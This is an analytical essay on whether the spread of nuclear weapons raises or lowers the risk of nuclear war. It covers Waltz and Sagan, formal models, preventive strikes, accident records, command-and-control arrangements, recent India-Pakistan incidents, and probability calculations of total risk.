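Waltz expected nuclear weapons to reduce both conventional and nuclear war among the states that have them. Others who believe in nuclear deterrence argue that if neither side dares to use nuclear weapons, each may feel safer starting a limited conventional war. Strategists call this the stability–instability paradox. Trager (2024), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, concludes that governments that seek stable nuclear relations with their rivals may lower the chance of nuclear war, but only by making conventional conflict more likely. He considers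 even the reduction in nuclear war uncertain.

The extra conventional wars matter because any of them could turn nuclear. *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance* formally models a dispute between two states over something important, but not important enough for either to launch a nuclear attack deliberately. They may still fight over it with conventional forces, which risks a nuclear war that neither chose.

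For a pair of nuclear-armed rivals, the yearly chance of nuclear use is roughly the chance of a war between them multiplied by the chance that such a war turns nuclear. If safer arsenals halve the second chance but make wars twice as common, the risk of nuclear use stays the same. India and Pakistan fought in the Kargil district of Kashmir in 1999, a year after both had tested weapons. The war stayed limited, as Waltz would expect, but their nuclear weapons had not prevented it.

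### Models in which risk rises and then falls

In the early 1980s some economists and political scientists tried to state the optimists' case formally. Intriligator and Brito (1981), in *Nuclear proliferation and the probability of nuclear war*, argued that under certain conditions the spread of nuclear weapons makes nuclear war less likely. According to the summary in Kugler and Zagare (1990), *The Long-Term Stability of Deterrence*, war becomes more likely when only a few states have nuclear weapons and their arsenals are small, because a possessor may be tempted to settle a serious dispute by striking first. As more states acquire large stockpiles, the probability of war falls and eventually approaches zero.

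The two economists' later work on arms races explains why large stockpiles matter. Each government has two thresholds for the damage it would expect to suffer in a war. It will not start a war if the expected damage is above the higher threshold, but war is still an option if the damage is below the lower one. Intriligator called the range between them "jittery deterrence", in which the government is not inclined to attack but nothing reliably stops it. If each side can inflict more damage than the other's higher threshold, both are deterred, and small changes in either arsenal make no difference.

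In this model, the United States and the Soviet Union reached mutual deterrence only around 1974, after a period when neither could deter the other and another when only the stronger side could. The model also implies that once both sides are deterred, extra weapons make them safer, and that an effective missile defence is dangerous because it reduces the damage its owner expects. Waltz thought a handful of hidden bombs would be enough to deter an attack, but in the model a new possessor may spend years in the dangerous period before mutual deterrence.

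The world came through those dangerous periods without a nuclear war, which is a problem for the model. The United States may have held back because it was content with the way things were. Kugler and Zagare find that explanation hard to extend to the Soviet Union, which did not attack China's small arsenal when relations between the two were at their worst. They think the model leaves luck as the most compelling explanation.

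The results also depend heavily on the model's assumptions. *Arms Races and War Initiation*, a critique from 1986, used other assumptions about when governments attack and what a nuclear war would be like. In most of the alternative versions, arms races were unlikely to produce a stable peace. Cutting arsenals to moderate levels did not increase the chance of war and might reduce it.

Bueno de Mesquita and Riker (1982), in *An Assessment of the Merits of Selective Nuclear Proliferation*, used a simpler mechanism. They assumed that a conflict may turn nuclear if only one side has the bomb, but is unlikely to if both do, because each fears retaliation. As the bomb spreads, the chance that a conflict between two states turns nuclear therefore rises at first, then falls to zero when every state is armed. Among four hostile neighbours, for example, the number of pairs in which only one side has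 the bomb is three when one state is armed, four when two are, three when three are, and zero when all four are.

| States armed, out of four | Pairs with one side armed | Pairs with both sides armed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 |

If all the danger is in the middle column, that of mixed pairs in which only one state has nuclear weapons, the danger peaks when half of the states are armed. This is a poor argument for letting the bomb spread across the world, because the United Nations has 193 members and the number of mixed pairs would keep growing until about 96 of those members were armed. Going from nine armed states to ten would raise the number of mixed pairs from 1,656 to 1,830, or by about a tenth.

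But most of those pairs have no quarrel, and Bueno de Mesquita and Riker argued for *selective* proliferation. Their reasoning works best when only one of two bitter rivals has the bomb. Arming the other makes both sides fear retaliation. They granted that proliferation has dangers but thought such lopsided rivalries might be more dangerous.

The argument is weaker if some risk remains when both sides are armed. With two rivals, arming the second reduces the danger if an armed pair is at all safer than a mixed pair, in which only one state is armed. With four, arming everybody is safer than leaving one state with a monopoly only if an armed pair is less than half as dangerous as a mixed one. With ten, it must be less than a fifth as dangerous. A second arsenal may also have little risk to remove. Nuclear-armed states have fought long wars against non-nuclear opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan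 and Iraq without using the bomb.

Berkowitz (1985), in *Proliferation, Deterrence, and the Likelihood of Nuclear War*, replied that the optimists' and pessimists' arguments were both logical and that each was probably true some of the time. Which one holds depends on how well nuclear powers can deter one another, represented in the table by the risk remaining in the right-hand column. Berkowitz thought the conditions for stable deterrence varied systematically, so analysts could work out whether a new arsenal would be a threat or an asset. He then applied this test to earlier cases of proliferation.

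Kugler and Zagare are less hopeful, because they doubt that nuclear weapons changed how leaders decide on war. They think leaders weigh marginal gains and losses, however terrible the total losses would be. The risk of war is greatest when a dissatisfied challenger draws level with a dominant power or overtakes it. Historically, such shifts led to major war only about half the time, so equality can also bring peace. But if they are right, giving the bomb to the weaker of two rivals could create the equality that makes war possible. Their evidence on major wars comes from before 1945, and they and the optimists disagree about whether it applies in the nuclear age.

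Intriligator himself later described possible chains of new nuclear states, starting from North Korea, Iran and Burma, as a "dangerous development" that research should help to prevent (*Peace Science and Peace Economics Can Help Win the Fight against Nuclear Proliferation*, 2011).

### How much caution is enough

Even if every new possessor makes the others more careful, total risk may still rise, because there is one more state that could start a nuclear war. Suppose there are N possessors, each with the same small per-possessor risk p. Total risk for the year is then about N × p. Now add a possessor, and suppose that all of them, including the newcomer, have a lower risk p′. Total risk stays the same if

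(N + 1) × p′ = N × p, so p′ = p × N/(N + 1)

For the total risk to stay the same when a new possessor is added, each possessor's risk, p, has to fall by a third going from two possessors to three, and by a tenth going from nine to ten. If the risk comes from pairs of possessors instead, each pair's risk has to fall further, because the number of pairs grows faster. It has to fall to (N − 1)/(N + 1) of its old value, where N is the number of possessors before the new one is added.

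| Number of possessors | Fall needed in risk per possessor | Fall needed in risk per pair |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 | 33% | 67% |
| 5 to 6 | 17% | 33% |
| 9 to 10 | 10% | 20% |
| 2 to 9 | 78% | 97% |

The bottom row covers the whole change since the early 1950s. Per-possessor risk has quite possibly fallen by more than 78 per cent since then, in which case the world is safer with nine possessors than it was with two. That alone would not show that Waltz was right, because only the part of the fall that new possessors caused supports his argument. Better locks on weapons, direct lines between leaders and the end of the Cold War could all have lowered the risk even if no new states had acquired weapons.

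The 10 percent fall in risk has to be an average over all ten possessors, and a newcomer would hardly change how Britain or India behaves. If the newcomer is as dangerous as the average existing possessor and only two of the nine become more careful, each of those two would have to halve its own risk to keep the total from rising. A nuclear-armed Iran would be such a case, since the United States and Israel are the existing possessors most likely to react. If only one state reacted, its risk would have to fall to zero.

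Brito and Intriligator (1996) returned to the subject in *Proliferation and the Probability of War*, fifteen years after their first model. They concluded that a model has to predict how much a new possessor raises or lowers each state's likelihood of starting a nuclear war, not just the direction of the change. They thought most models in economics and political science could not do this, and advised caution about the whole formal debate.

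A new possessor can raise total risk even if it makes all the others more cautious. If each of nine possessors has a 1 per cent chance (p) of catastrophic use in a year, total risk for the year is 8.6 per cent. If a tenth joins and p drops to 0.95 per cent for everybody, total risk rises to 9.1 per cent. If p drops to 0.85 per cent, total risk falls to 8.2 per cent. Waltz's reasons for expecting caution are equally good in both cases, but neither his argument nor those of his critics can show whether p would fall by 5 per cent or by 15 per cent.

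Brito and Intriligator also thought that proliferation probably affects the risk mainly through accidents and other inadvertent behaviour. If fear of retaliation restrains only deliberate attacks, this makes break-even harder to reach. Suppose half of p comes from deliberate decisions and half from mistakes, and a tenth possessor changes only the first half. Deliberate risk then has to fall by a fifth, rather than a tenth, to keep the total risk unchanged. If mistakes account for nine-tenths of p, deliberate attacks would have to disappear altogether.

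### Attacks on states that are nearly there

The break-even condition compares the world before a state gets the bomb with the world after. The years when the state is building the bomb can also be dangerous, because an enemy may attack before it is ready. Strategists call this a *preventive* attack, whereas a *pre-emptive* strike is meant to blunt an attack that seems about to happen.

Governments considered preventive attacks long before anyone carried one out. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, warned in 1960 that his country would attack if it became sure that Israel was building a bomb. The United States and the Soviet Union both considered striking China's early programme. In June 1981 Israel bombed a nuclear reactor in Iraq. Waltz, writing soon afterwards, called it the first preventive strike on a nuclear programme.

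Waltz did not expect the strike on Iraq to achieve much. A state that attacks early can leave the other side able to start again, so it must be ready to bomb repeatedly or occupy the country. If it waits, it can no longer be sure that its enemy has no bomb. Waltz thought the strike had made Arab governments more determined to get nuclear weapons, and that those that tried would be more secretive.

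The attacks on Iran fit part of this prediction. Israel and the United States were at war with Iran again within nine months of the June 2025 strikes, and inspectors no longer know where its enriched uranium is. But the inspectors have seen no sign of rebuilding at the bombed plants. Syria counts more clearly against Waltz, because it never rebuilt the reactor that Israel destroyed in 2007. Preventive attacks can evidently delay a programme for a long time, but it is too early to say whether they have done so in Iran.

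Optimism about deterrence helps explain why governments run these risks. Waltz wrote that if the United States had thought Iraq had a few bombs in 1990, it would have had to respond to the invasion of Kuwait differently, perhaps with only an embargo. A government that believes him has a strong reason to strike before its enemy gets the bomb, because the better nuclear weapons protect their owner, the more the government stands to lose by waiting.

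None of these attacks involved nuclear weapons, so their direct contribution to total risk may be small, but they still count against any later benefit. Suppose that a new arsenal eventually lowers the total annual risk by 0.1 percentage points, but that the transition carries a one-off 2 per cent chance of nuclear use. It would take twenty years at the lower risk to offset the risk of the transition.

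Efforts to stop proliferation also cause non-nuclear harm. In *Should We Let the Bomb Spread?*, a 2016 collection introduced by Sokolski, Mueller blames these efforts for the war in Iraq. Victor Gilinsky, a former American nuclear regulator, replies in the same book that this was not why the United States invaded, and that Mueller goes too far in treating the spread of the bomb as harmless.

### Whether America's allies should have their own weapons

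The debate over selective proliferation is now mostly about American allies. As a candidate in 2016, Donald Trump raised the possibility of Japan and South Korea having nuclear weapons, and his return to office in 2025 made many allied governments less sure of American protection. In March 2025 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, opened a debate on whether France's arsenal could protect other European countries. Two days later Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, told parliament that his country should look at options that included nuclear weapons. In repeated polls, about seven in ten South Koreans have said they want their country to have its own nuclear weapons.

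Extending French nuclear protection to Poland would leave the number of nuclear-armed states at nine, but it would create more situations in which France might use its weapons. A Polish, Japanese or South Korean bomb would raise the number to ten.

In Sokolski's collection, Harvey Sapolsky, a former director of the security studies programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues for letting allies acquire nuclear weapons. He says the main cost of American guarantees is maintaining conventional forces to defend countries that could defend themselves. He expects deterrence to work for allies as it has for others, and considers allied arsenals safer and cheaper than the present arrangement. Waltz's point about credibility supports him, since it is easier to believe that South Korea would retaliate for the destruction of Seoul than that an American president would risk Los Angeles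 to do so.

Seth Carus of the American National Defense University replies that people in government have good reasons for ignoring such arguments. They worry about the destructiveness of the weapons, the fragility of deterrence between some states, and the risk that new arsenals would make crises less stable. They also want to preserve American power over emerging nuclear states, so they have a reason to oppose the spread of the bomb even if it made war less likely. Sokolski grants that further spread might conceivably be beneficial, but thinks the potential harm is large enough to argue against trying it. Johnson's 1965 committee would have added that when an ally arms, other states usually do too. A South Korean bomb would put pressure on Japan, and a Japanese bomb would alarm China.

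South Korea looks like the case that Bueno de Mesquita and Riker had in mind, since its main enemy has nuclear weapons and it does not. But the United States has already promised to retaliate on its behalf. If North Korea's leaders believe that promise, a South Korean arsenal would make them only a little more cautious and would add another possessor. If they don't believe it, the arsenal could make them much more cautious. Much of the disagreement about total risk therefore depends on how believable the American promise is.

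A new arsenal takes years to build and protect, and a hostile neighbour may attack in the meantime. Waltz thought Britain and France got through this stage safely because American nuclear weapons made it too dangerous for the Soviet Union to destroy their early forces. This is a difficulty for advocates of allied arsenals, since an ally that builds a bomb because it no longer trusts the American guarantee would have to depend on that guarantee until the bomb was ready.

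## Accidents and unauthorised use in each new arsenal

Deterrence can restrain a government that is deciding whether to attack, but it cannot stop a bomb from exploding when the bomber carrying it crashes. When an officer fires a missile against orders, the decision is his and not that of the government the enemy is trying to deter. A leader who reacts to a false alarm believes that deterrence has already failed. These cases look like the strongest support for the counting argument, because Waltz's reasons for expecting caution are weakest there.

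The assumption that countries' risks are independent is also more plausible for accidents than for wars, because a bomber crash in one country does not affect the chance of a crash in another. A tenth arsenal would add its own risk of accidents, and greater fear of war among the other nine possessors could not offset it.

Herman Kahn (1962), in *Some Problems in the Near Future*, expected the spread of nuclear weapons to make inadvertent war more likely because there would be more weapons and many more organisations, "each with different standards of training, organization, and degrees of responsibility". He expected misunderstood orders, lax discipline and unauthorised acts to become more common, especially where the army or the government was weak.

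Kahn also pointed out that a mistake need not set off a wider war, and that every accident would bring pressure to reform the system. If he was right about reform, the risk in each arsenal should fall after every accident instead of staying constant. Whether military organisations learn this way has been disputed ever since.

### Sagan's theory of nuclear organisations

In *More Will Be Worse*, a chapter he developed from a 1994 article, Sagan objected that Waltz treats a state as one sensible person. Large organisations manage nuclear weapons, and their members mostly follow routines. They look for trouble where they have found it before, settle for the first acceptable option, and protect the interests of their own unit. Sagan thought these habits could defeat deterrence even when everyone in the government wanted to avoid nuclear war.

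He expected military officers to favour preventive war more than civilians do, because they tend to think war is inevitable and leave its political aftermath to others. In August 1953 General Nathan Twining warned the American chiefs of staff that the country's survival might soon depend on the whims of "proven barbarians" in Moscow, and he wanted the country to be ready for general war before then. Truman and Eisenhower both rejected preventive war, but a state with weak civilian control may have nobody who can reject it.

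Sagan argued that armed forces neglect to protect their weapons, and he took some of his evidence from the American and Soviet navies. American naval leaders did not want ballistic-missile submarines, now usually considered the hardest nuclear weapons to destroy, because they feared losing money for ships. Civilians had to push the programme through. The Soviet navy gave away its missile submarines' patrol plans by sending unencrypted messages through an undersea cable and putting up a sign on the beach telling fishermen not to anchor there. The Americans found the cable and tapped it.

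Governments tend to keep vulnerable weapons on high alert, which makes mistakes more likely. Sagan's account of accidents built on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable over time in systems whose parts interact in ways that nobody planned or can easily follow, and whose steps follow each other so quickly that there is little time to correct a mistake. A nuclear force on alert has both features, and it is designed to act quickly.

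Even a safety measure can cause trouble in such a system. The United States had a radar at Thule in Greenland to warn of Soviet missiles. If the radar went silent, commanders could not tell whether the link had broken or an attack had begun, so they kept a B-52 bomber armed with thermonuclear weapons circling above the base as a check. According to Sagan, nobody at headquarters had imagined that the bomber might crash and one of its bombs explode, which would have looked like proof of a Soviet attack. A B-52 did crash near Thule in January 1968. Its bombs spread radioactive material but did not cause a nuclear explosion.

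Sagan's evidence on learning gives little reason to share Kahn's hope of reform. During the Cuban missile crisis, officers at Malmstrom air base in Montana rigged their missiles so that they could launch them on their own. When investigators came, somebody altered the evidence to hide this from higher authorities. Sagan argues that this happens because senior officers find it easier to punish an operator than to change a procedure, so operators learn not to report mistakes.

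He gave five reasons to expect worse from new nuclear states:

- Poor states may build crude weapons. A United Nations inspector said of one Iraqi design that a rifle bullet could set it off.
- Secret programmes escape outside criticism and cannot use full-scale tests to improve safety.
- Neighbours have only minutes to check a warning, whereas the superpowers began with hours.
- Rulers who fear a strike on the capital may let subordinates decide when to fire.
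- Political unrest can lead to hasty transport or reckless tests. In October 1966, during the Cultural Revolution, China fired a missile 800 kilometres across its own territory with a live nuclear warhead on board.

Iraq showed how the fourth danger might arise, though with other weapons. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Saddam Hussein authorised certain commanders to fire biological and chemical weapons at Israel if they believed a nuclear weapon had hit Baghdad. During the war, an American air strike on an ammunition store near Basra caused an explosion so large that the Soviet and Israeli governments asked Washington whether it had used a nuclear weapon.

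Waltz thought such dangers were temporary. He argued that all nuclear forces start out crude, and that the United States, the Soviet Union and China had controlled theirs even when relations between them were at their worst. New nuclear states would have every incentive to be careful, since a stray warhead could bring retaliation. He also asked whom rival factions would aim at during civil unrest. Sagan replied that factions fighting over a base could set off a weapon without aiming it at anyone.

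The American government also had every incentive to keep its missiles under control in 1962, and that did not stop the officers at Malmstrom. But Sagan's own advice weakens the case for counting organisations, because it implies that a new arsenal can be safer than an old one. He thought most of the safety problems would stay dormant as long as new nuclear states did not deploy fully assembled weapons. He wanted the United States and Russia to copy some of the newcomers, which kept small arsenals of unassembled weapons, stored away from the missiles and under civilian control.

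### What accident risk scales with

How much a tenth arsenal would add to accident risk depends heavily on what that risk grows with. Suppose the new nuclear state has twenty warheads. The nine current nuclear states have about 9,745 in their military stockpiles. Roughly 2,000 of those are on high alert, and nearly all of the warheads on high alert are American or Russian.

| If accident risk grows with the number of | Today | With a tenth arsenal | Increase |
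|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations | 9 | 10 | 11% |
| Stockpiled warheads | 9,745 | 9,765 | 0.2% |
| Warheads on high alert | about 2,000 | 2,000 to 2,020 | 0% to 1% |

If the risk of accidents and unauthorised use is proportional to the number of warheads, a new nuclear state with twenty warheads would add little to it. The existing nuclear states added more than six times that number to their stockpiles during 2025. For the new arsenal to add 11 per cent to the total risk, each of its warheads would have to be about 54 times as dangerous as the average existing one. That is conceivable for a crude bomb on a truck during a war, but hard to believe for one stored in a vault.

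American experience does not fit any of the three rules well. Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller, in *The Fragile Balance of Terror*, edited by Narang and Sagan (2022), cite a count of nineteen American accidents with nuclear weapons in the 1950s, twelve in the 1960s and one between 1970 and 1980. One state ran the arsenal throughout, and the stockpile shrank only from about 26,000 warheads to about 24,000 over the 1970s, too little to explain the fall in accidents.

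The most likely cause is that civilian leaders stopped routine flights of nuclear-armed bombers in 1968, after a series of crashes. Accidents of this kind seem to depend mainly on how often people fly, move and assemble the weapons. Unauthorised use depends more on how many people can fire one, and the risk from false alarms depends more on the warning system and the time available to check a warning. A small new arsenal in storage would therefore add little risk of any kind, but moving it to its launchers in a crisis could add a lot.

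### Sixty incidents

Baum and colleagues compiled 60 incidents between 1945 and January 2018 that may have risked nuclear war, including the one nuclear war that happened. Four involve non-state groups or thieves seeking uranium or other bomb material. The table sorts the other 56 by the state whose weapons, threats or warning systems were most involved, though a few could go in either of two columns.

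| Type of incident | United States | Soviet Union or Russia | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate threats, plans and use | 17 | 5 | 7 |
| Unintended escalation | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Unauthorised use or theft | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Accidents with weapons | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| False alarms | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 33 | 13 | 10 |

Thirteen of the eighteen accidents and false alarms are American. The only one outside the two largest arsenals happened in 1966, when a short circuit gave a French bomber crew a false order and they took off with a live nuclear weapon. If incidents rose in proportion to the number of organisations and the years they existed, the United States, with about a sixth of the state-years, would have about three of the eighteen. The two largest arsenals together would have six, but they have seventeen. On its face, this is good evidence that large, highly alert forces produce most of the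 incidents.

Uneven disclosure accounts for some of the concentration. Baum and colleagues expected that they had found a larger share of US incidents than of other countries' incidents, because the United States is relatively open and researchers have studied it closely. Many Soviet incidents may be missing. The Soviet Union eventually had more warheads than the United States ever did and kept many of them on alert, yet it and Russia have only four of the eighteen entries. Bell and Miller mention three Soviet submarines that exploded or caught fire in the 1980s, at least two of them with nuclear weapons on board, but none of these accidents is in the dataset.

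The omissions may be worse for China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea, for which the list has no accidents or false alarms. It has none for Britain either. This is some evidence that small arsenals have fewer incidents, but governments that hide their nuclear operations would probably hide their accidents too. The dataset therefore shows that the two largest nuclear powers had many close calls, but it gives very little idea of how many the others had.

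Five of the 23 accidents, false alarms and cases of unintended escalation happened within nine days, from 25 October to 2 November 1962. In one, a bear was mistaken for an intruder at a base in Minnesota. At an air base in Wisconsin, the intruder alarm sounded the launch signal instead, and nuclear-armed bombers headed for the runway. Three days later, radar operators mistook a satellite for a missile while a test tape simulating an attack was running, and reported that it was about to hit Florida.

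Five of the 23 incidents in more than seventy years happened within nine days, during the Cuban missile crisis. Historians have studied that crisis more closely than any other week of the nuclear age, which probably inflates the count, but the cluster is still striking. It supports the objection that Sagan's theory leaves out what political leaders were doing at the time. On this view, the most dangerous accidents tend to happen because a leader with new nuclear weapons has set out to change the status quo, as Khrushchev did by sending missiles to Cuba. Blaming the organisation alone exaggerates its part, and an accident in quiet times is much less likely to lead to war. If crises do produce most of the danger, a new nuclear state that avoids them adds little risk through accidents, even if its armed forces are prone to them.

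### How close they came

Experts disagree about how close these incidents came to nuclear war. Patricia Lewis and colleagues argued in 2014 that many came quite close, while Bruno Tertrais argued in 2017 that none since the Second World War had. Baum and colleagues, who cite both surveys, did not try to score the sixty incidents, partly because of this disagreement.

Some of the disagreement is about facts. John Bordne, who served in an American missile crew on Okinawa, has said that his unit received a mistaken order to launch 32 nuclear missiles in October 1962. Others dispute his account, and the order may never have been given. The NATO exercise Able Archer caused some alarm among Soviet leaders in November 1983, but historians still disagree about how much.

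In other cases the facts are fairly clear, but people disagree about what they mean. In January 1961 a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two nuclear bombs. Five of the six safety devices on one of them failed. McNamara took this as a narrow escape, while an optimist would say that engineers fit six devices because some may fail. How narrow the escape was depends on how likely the sixth device was to fail once the crash had defeated the other five, and the fact that it held is not enough to determine that.

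In November 1979 a technician loaded a training tape into a live computer at the American air defence command, and screens showed a massive Soviet attack. Bomber crews prepared to take off. According to Bell and Miller, President Carter's national security adviser was a few minutes from waking him to discuss a nuclear response. But separate radars and satellites showed no missiles, so officers ended their conference on the threat after six minutes.

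A new nuclear state may have no second source of information to check a warning against. Its neighbours' missiles may also arrive within minutes, leaving little time to check. However, a government that has no early warning system, or no plan to launch before enemy missiles land, cannot fire because of a computer fault like the one in 1979. Its leaders are more likely to misread events such as troop movements, a large explosion or a sudden loss of contact with the capital.

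### Who can fire the newer weapons

Every nuclear state wants its weapons to always fire when the proper authority orders it, and never otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the *always/never dilemma*, because measures that help with one aim usually hurt the other. A coded lock makes it harder for a rogue officer to fire, but if an attack kills the people who have the codes, nobody can retaliate. Letting commanders fire on their own makes retaliation possible after such an attack, but also makes unauthorised use easier.

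Feaver and Giles Arceneaux, in the same 2022 collection, compare how states other than the two superpowers have handled the dilemma. They classify states by when officers gain the ability to fire, because every government must give them that control at some stage if it wants to use its weapons.

| When officers gain the ability to fire | States |
|---|---|
| In peacetime | Britain; France, at least during the Cold War |
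| Early in a crisis | Pakistan; probably North Korea |
| Late in a crisis | China, India, South Africa; probably Israel |

An older nuclear state can have looser control over its weapons than a newer one. No electronic lock prevents Britain's submarine crews from launching their missiles, and each commander has a letter from the prime minister with instructions in case contact with London is lost. South Africa stored each bomb as two halves in separate vaults. Both countries had professional armed forces, so the difference reflects how they wanted to use their weapons more than how disciplined their forces were.

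Arceneaux and Feaver worry most about Pakistan and North Korea, which hold weapons centrally in peacetime but are likely to release them early in a crisis. An enemy could mistakenly see these preparations as the start of an attack, and political control would weaken just when confusion was greatest. Pakistan puts code locks on its warheads and keeps them apart from its missiles, but technical teams at the bases can probably bypass the locks. North Korea adopted a law in September 2022 that provides for an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers the country's nuclear command.

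Arceneaux and Feaver found no accidental or unauthorised use in any of these states so far, which is a better record than pessimists feared. Their evidence is limited, though, particularly for Israel and North Korea, and some controls have loosened. India once kept nearly all its weapons disassembled, but it now stores some missiles in sealed canisters with the warheads attached, and it has had a nuclear-armed submarine since 2016. Changes like these can increase the risk of an accident even while the number of nuclear-armed states stays at nine.

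Some scholars argue that new nuclear states are the riskiest and become more careful with experience, but Bell and Miller doubt this. Armed forces keep their accidents secret, so new nuclear states can learn less from the superpowers' mistakes. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also forbids the recognised nuclear powers from helping others acquire nuclear weapons, and American officials took this to rule out helping Pakistan with electronic locks. Pakistan, in turn, had reason to suspect that safety advice was meant to make its weapons harder to use.

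Bell and Miller add that India and Pakistan became less cautious with experience. Pakistan concluded that its bomb let it support attacks on India at lower risk, and India responded by making its own forces readier. This is good evidence that experience does not always calm a rivalry, but most of it concerns strategy rather than the everyday handling of weapons. A state could become more aggressive towards its neighbour and still get better at preventing accidents.

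### A stray missile and a four-day war

On 9 March 2022, India's air force accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan. The missile carried no warhead. It crashed near Mian Channu, more than 100 kilometres inside the country, and killed nobody. India admitted the launch two days later and blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. An official inquiry later found that officers had not followed standard procedures, and the government dismissed three of them.

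India punished the operators, as Sagan would have predicted, though they may well have been at fault. The accident also shows that a nuclear-armed state's conventional weapons can create a nuclear danger. India uses the BrahMos as a conventional missile, but Pakistani officers could not tell what this one carried. They tracked it and did not retaliate, which gives the optimists some support. It helped that the two countries were not in a crisis and that only one missile came.

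Three years later, on 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and on 7 May India struck what it called terrorist camps across the border. The two countries then fought for four days with aircraft, drones and missiles. On 10 May Indian missiles hit the Nur Khan air base in Rawalpindi, close to the headquarters of the military body that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Reports that day said Pakistan had called a meeting of its top nuclear authority, but its defence minister denied it. A ceasefire began the same afternoon.

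There is no public evidence that either side prepared nuclear weapons for use, so deterrence may have worked as Waltz expected. But a stray missile would have been far more dangerous that week than in March 2022. India was deliberately firing BrahMos missiles at Pakistani bases, so Pakistan would have had no reason to think that one of them was a mistake. If the fighting had gone on, Pakistan would probably have begun taking its warheads out of storage and attaching them to missiles while Indian strikes continued around them.

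## When possessors differ and when their risks are linked

During the four days of fighting in May 2025, India and Pakistan were far more likely to use nuclear weapons than Britain or France, and the danger from each depended on what the other did. The counting formula instead assumes that every country poses the same risk, independently of the others. Allowing the risks to differ hardly changes the total risk, but allowing them to depend on each other can change it a great deal, and may lower the chance of any nuclear use while raising the chance of a very large war.

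### One dangerous possessor among nine

Suppose each of nine possessors has a risk of 0.5 per cent a year. Total risk is 1 − 0.995^9, or 4.4 per cent. Now suppose one possessor has a risk of 4.1 per cent and the other eight have 0.05 per cent each. The average is still 0.5 per cent, and total risk is 1 − 0.959 × 0.9995^8, or 4.5 per cent.

The total rises slightly because of overlap. If two possessors both start nuclear use in the same year, that is still only one year with nuclear use in it. For two possessors with risks a and b,

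total risk = a + b − ab

where ab is the chance that both start in the same year. If a and b have a fixed sum, ab is largest when they are equal, so any inequality shrinks the overlap and raises the total. Large numbers make this easier to see. Two risks of 50 per cent give a total of 75 per cent, while risks of 90 and 10 per cent give 91 per cent. The rule holds for any number of possessors, because evening out the risks of any two of them, with their sum unchanged, always lowers the total.

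When risks are small, the chance of catastrophic use by more than one possessor is tiny, so spreading the risk unevenly barely changes the total. With nine possessors averaging 0.5 per cent, the total risk is between 4.41 and 4.5 per cent for any distribution.

For anyone who wants to lower the total, though, it matters a great deal who carries the risk.

| Change | If all nine are equal | If one of the nine is dangerous |
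|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4% | 4.5% |
| An ordinary possessor disarms | 3.9% | 4.4% |
| The dangerous possessor disarms | – | 0.4% |
| A tenth joins, with a p of 0.05% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| A tenth joins, with a p of 4.1% | 8.3% | 8.4% |

In the right-hand column, eight possessors can mean a total risk of 4.4 per cent or 0.4 per cent, and ten can mean 4.5 or 8.4. When possessors differ this much, their number is a poor guide to the total risk. Disarmament is one remedy, but lowering the dangerous possessor's risk to the level of the others would also cut the total to under half a per cent, with all nine arsenals still in place.

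Nobody can measure these risks, so people disagree about which possessor, if any, is the dangerous one. Narang and Sagan think the newer nuclear states pose a greater risk than the rivalry between the United States and Russia, although they wrote in 2022 that this depended on the outcome of the war in Ukraine. They worry most about personalist dictatorships, in which one ruler faces few checks. By their account, these are the only regimes that have tried to build nuclear weapons after signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Such rulers are more likely to want the bomb but less likely to get it, because their weak bureaucracies struggle to run large scientific projects.

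If that is right, the states trying to become the tenth possessor are not a random sample, and the newcomer's p may well be above average. But this is evidence about which states want nuclear weapons, and only indirectly about which would use them. The United States, the only state that has used them in war, was a democracy when it did so, and most of the known false alarms also happened there.

### Not knowing how dangerous the world is

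So far each possessor's risk has been a known number. Shared uncertainty means not knowing the true level of a risk common to all possessors or all years. It lowers the total chance of catastrophic use, sometimes by a very large amount, whereas inequality among possessors' risks raises it.

Nine possessors over a century make 900 state-years. If p, the chance that a possessor uses a nuclear weapon in a given year, is known to be 0.5 per cent, the chance of at least one use over the century is 1 − 0.995^900, or about 99 per cent. Now suppose p is equally likely to be 0.01 per cent or 0.99 per cent, and that whichever value is true holds for every possessor in every year. The average is still 0.5 per cent, but the chance of at least one use is 8.6 per cent if the lower value is true and 99.99 per cent if the higher one is, which gives an overall chance of about 54 per cent.

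This is because most of the expected uses fall in the same world. At an average of 0.5 per cent, the expected number of uses over 900 state-years is 4.5, whether or not p is certain (assuming that one use doesn't change the chance of the next). With shared uncertainty, the expected number is about nine in the dangerous world and about 0.1 in the safe one. Uses after the first don't affect the probability of at least one use in the century, so the other eight in the dangerous world add nothing to it.

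The chance of getting through the century without any use is (1 − p)^900, or about 1 per cent when p is 0.5 per cent. Raising p to 0.99 per cent lowers that chance by only about 1 percentage point, while lowering p to 0.01 per cent raises it to 91 per cent. This is an example of Jensen's inequality, which implies that, for a given average p, shared uncertainty can never raise the probability of at least one use.

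The word "shared" is essential. The same two values of p give very different answers when they are arranged differently.

| How the risk is arranged, over 900 state-years | Chance of at least one use |
|---|---|
| Everyone has a known p of 0.5% | 98.9% |
| Half the state-years have a p of 0.01% and half 0.99% | 98.9% |
| Each possessor has its own even chance of being at 0.01% or 0.99% | 96.9% |
| All possessors are at 0.01%, or all are at 0.99%, with an even chance of each | 54.3% |

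If each possessor's risk is a separate unknown, at least one of the nine is almost certain to be dangerous. The world has a good chance of being safe only if a single unknown determines the risk for all of them. Both kinds of unknown probably matter. The quality of Pakistan's code locks affects only Pakistan's risk, but nobody knows how well nuclear deterrence works in general or how easily a small war turns nuclear, and both affect every possessor's risk.

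Shared uncertainty has little effect on total risk over short periods. For nine possessors, it lowers that risk from 4.4 to 4.3 per cent over one year, but from 36 to 30 per cent over ten.

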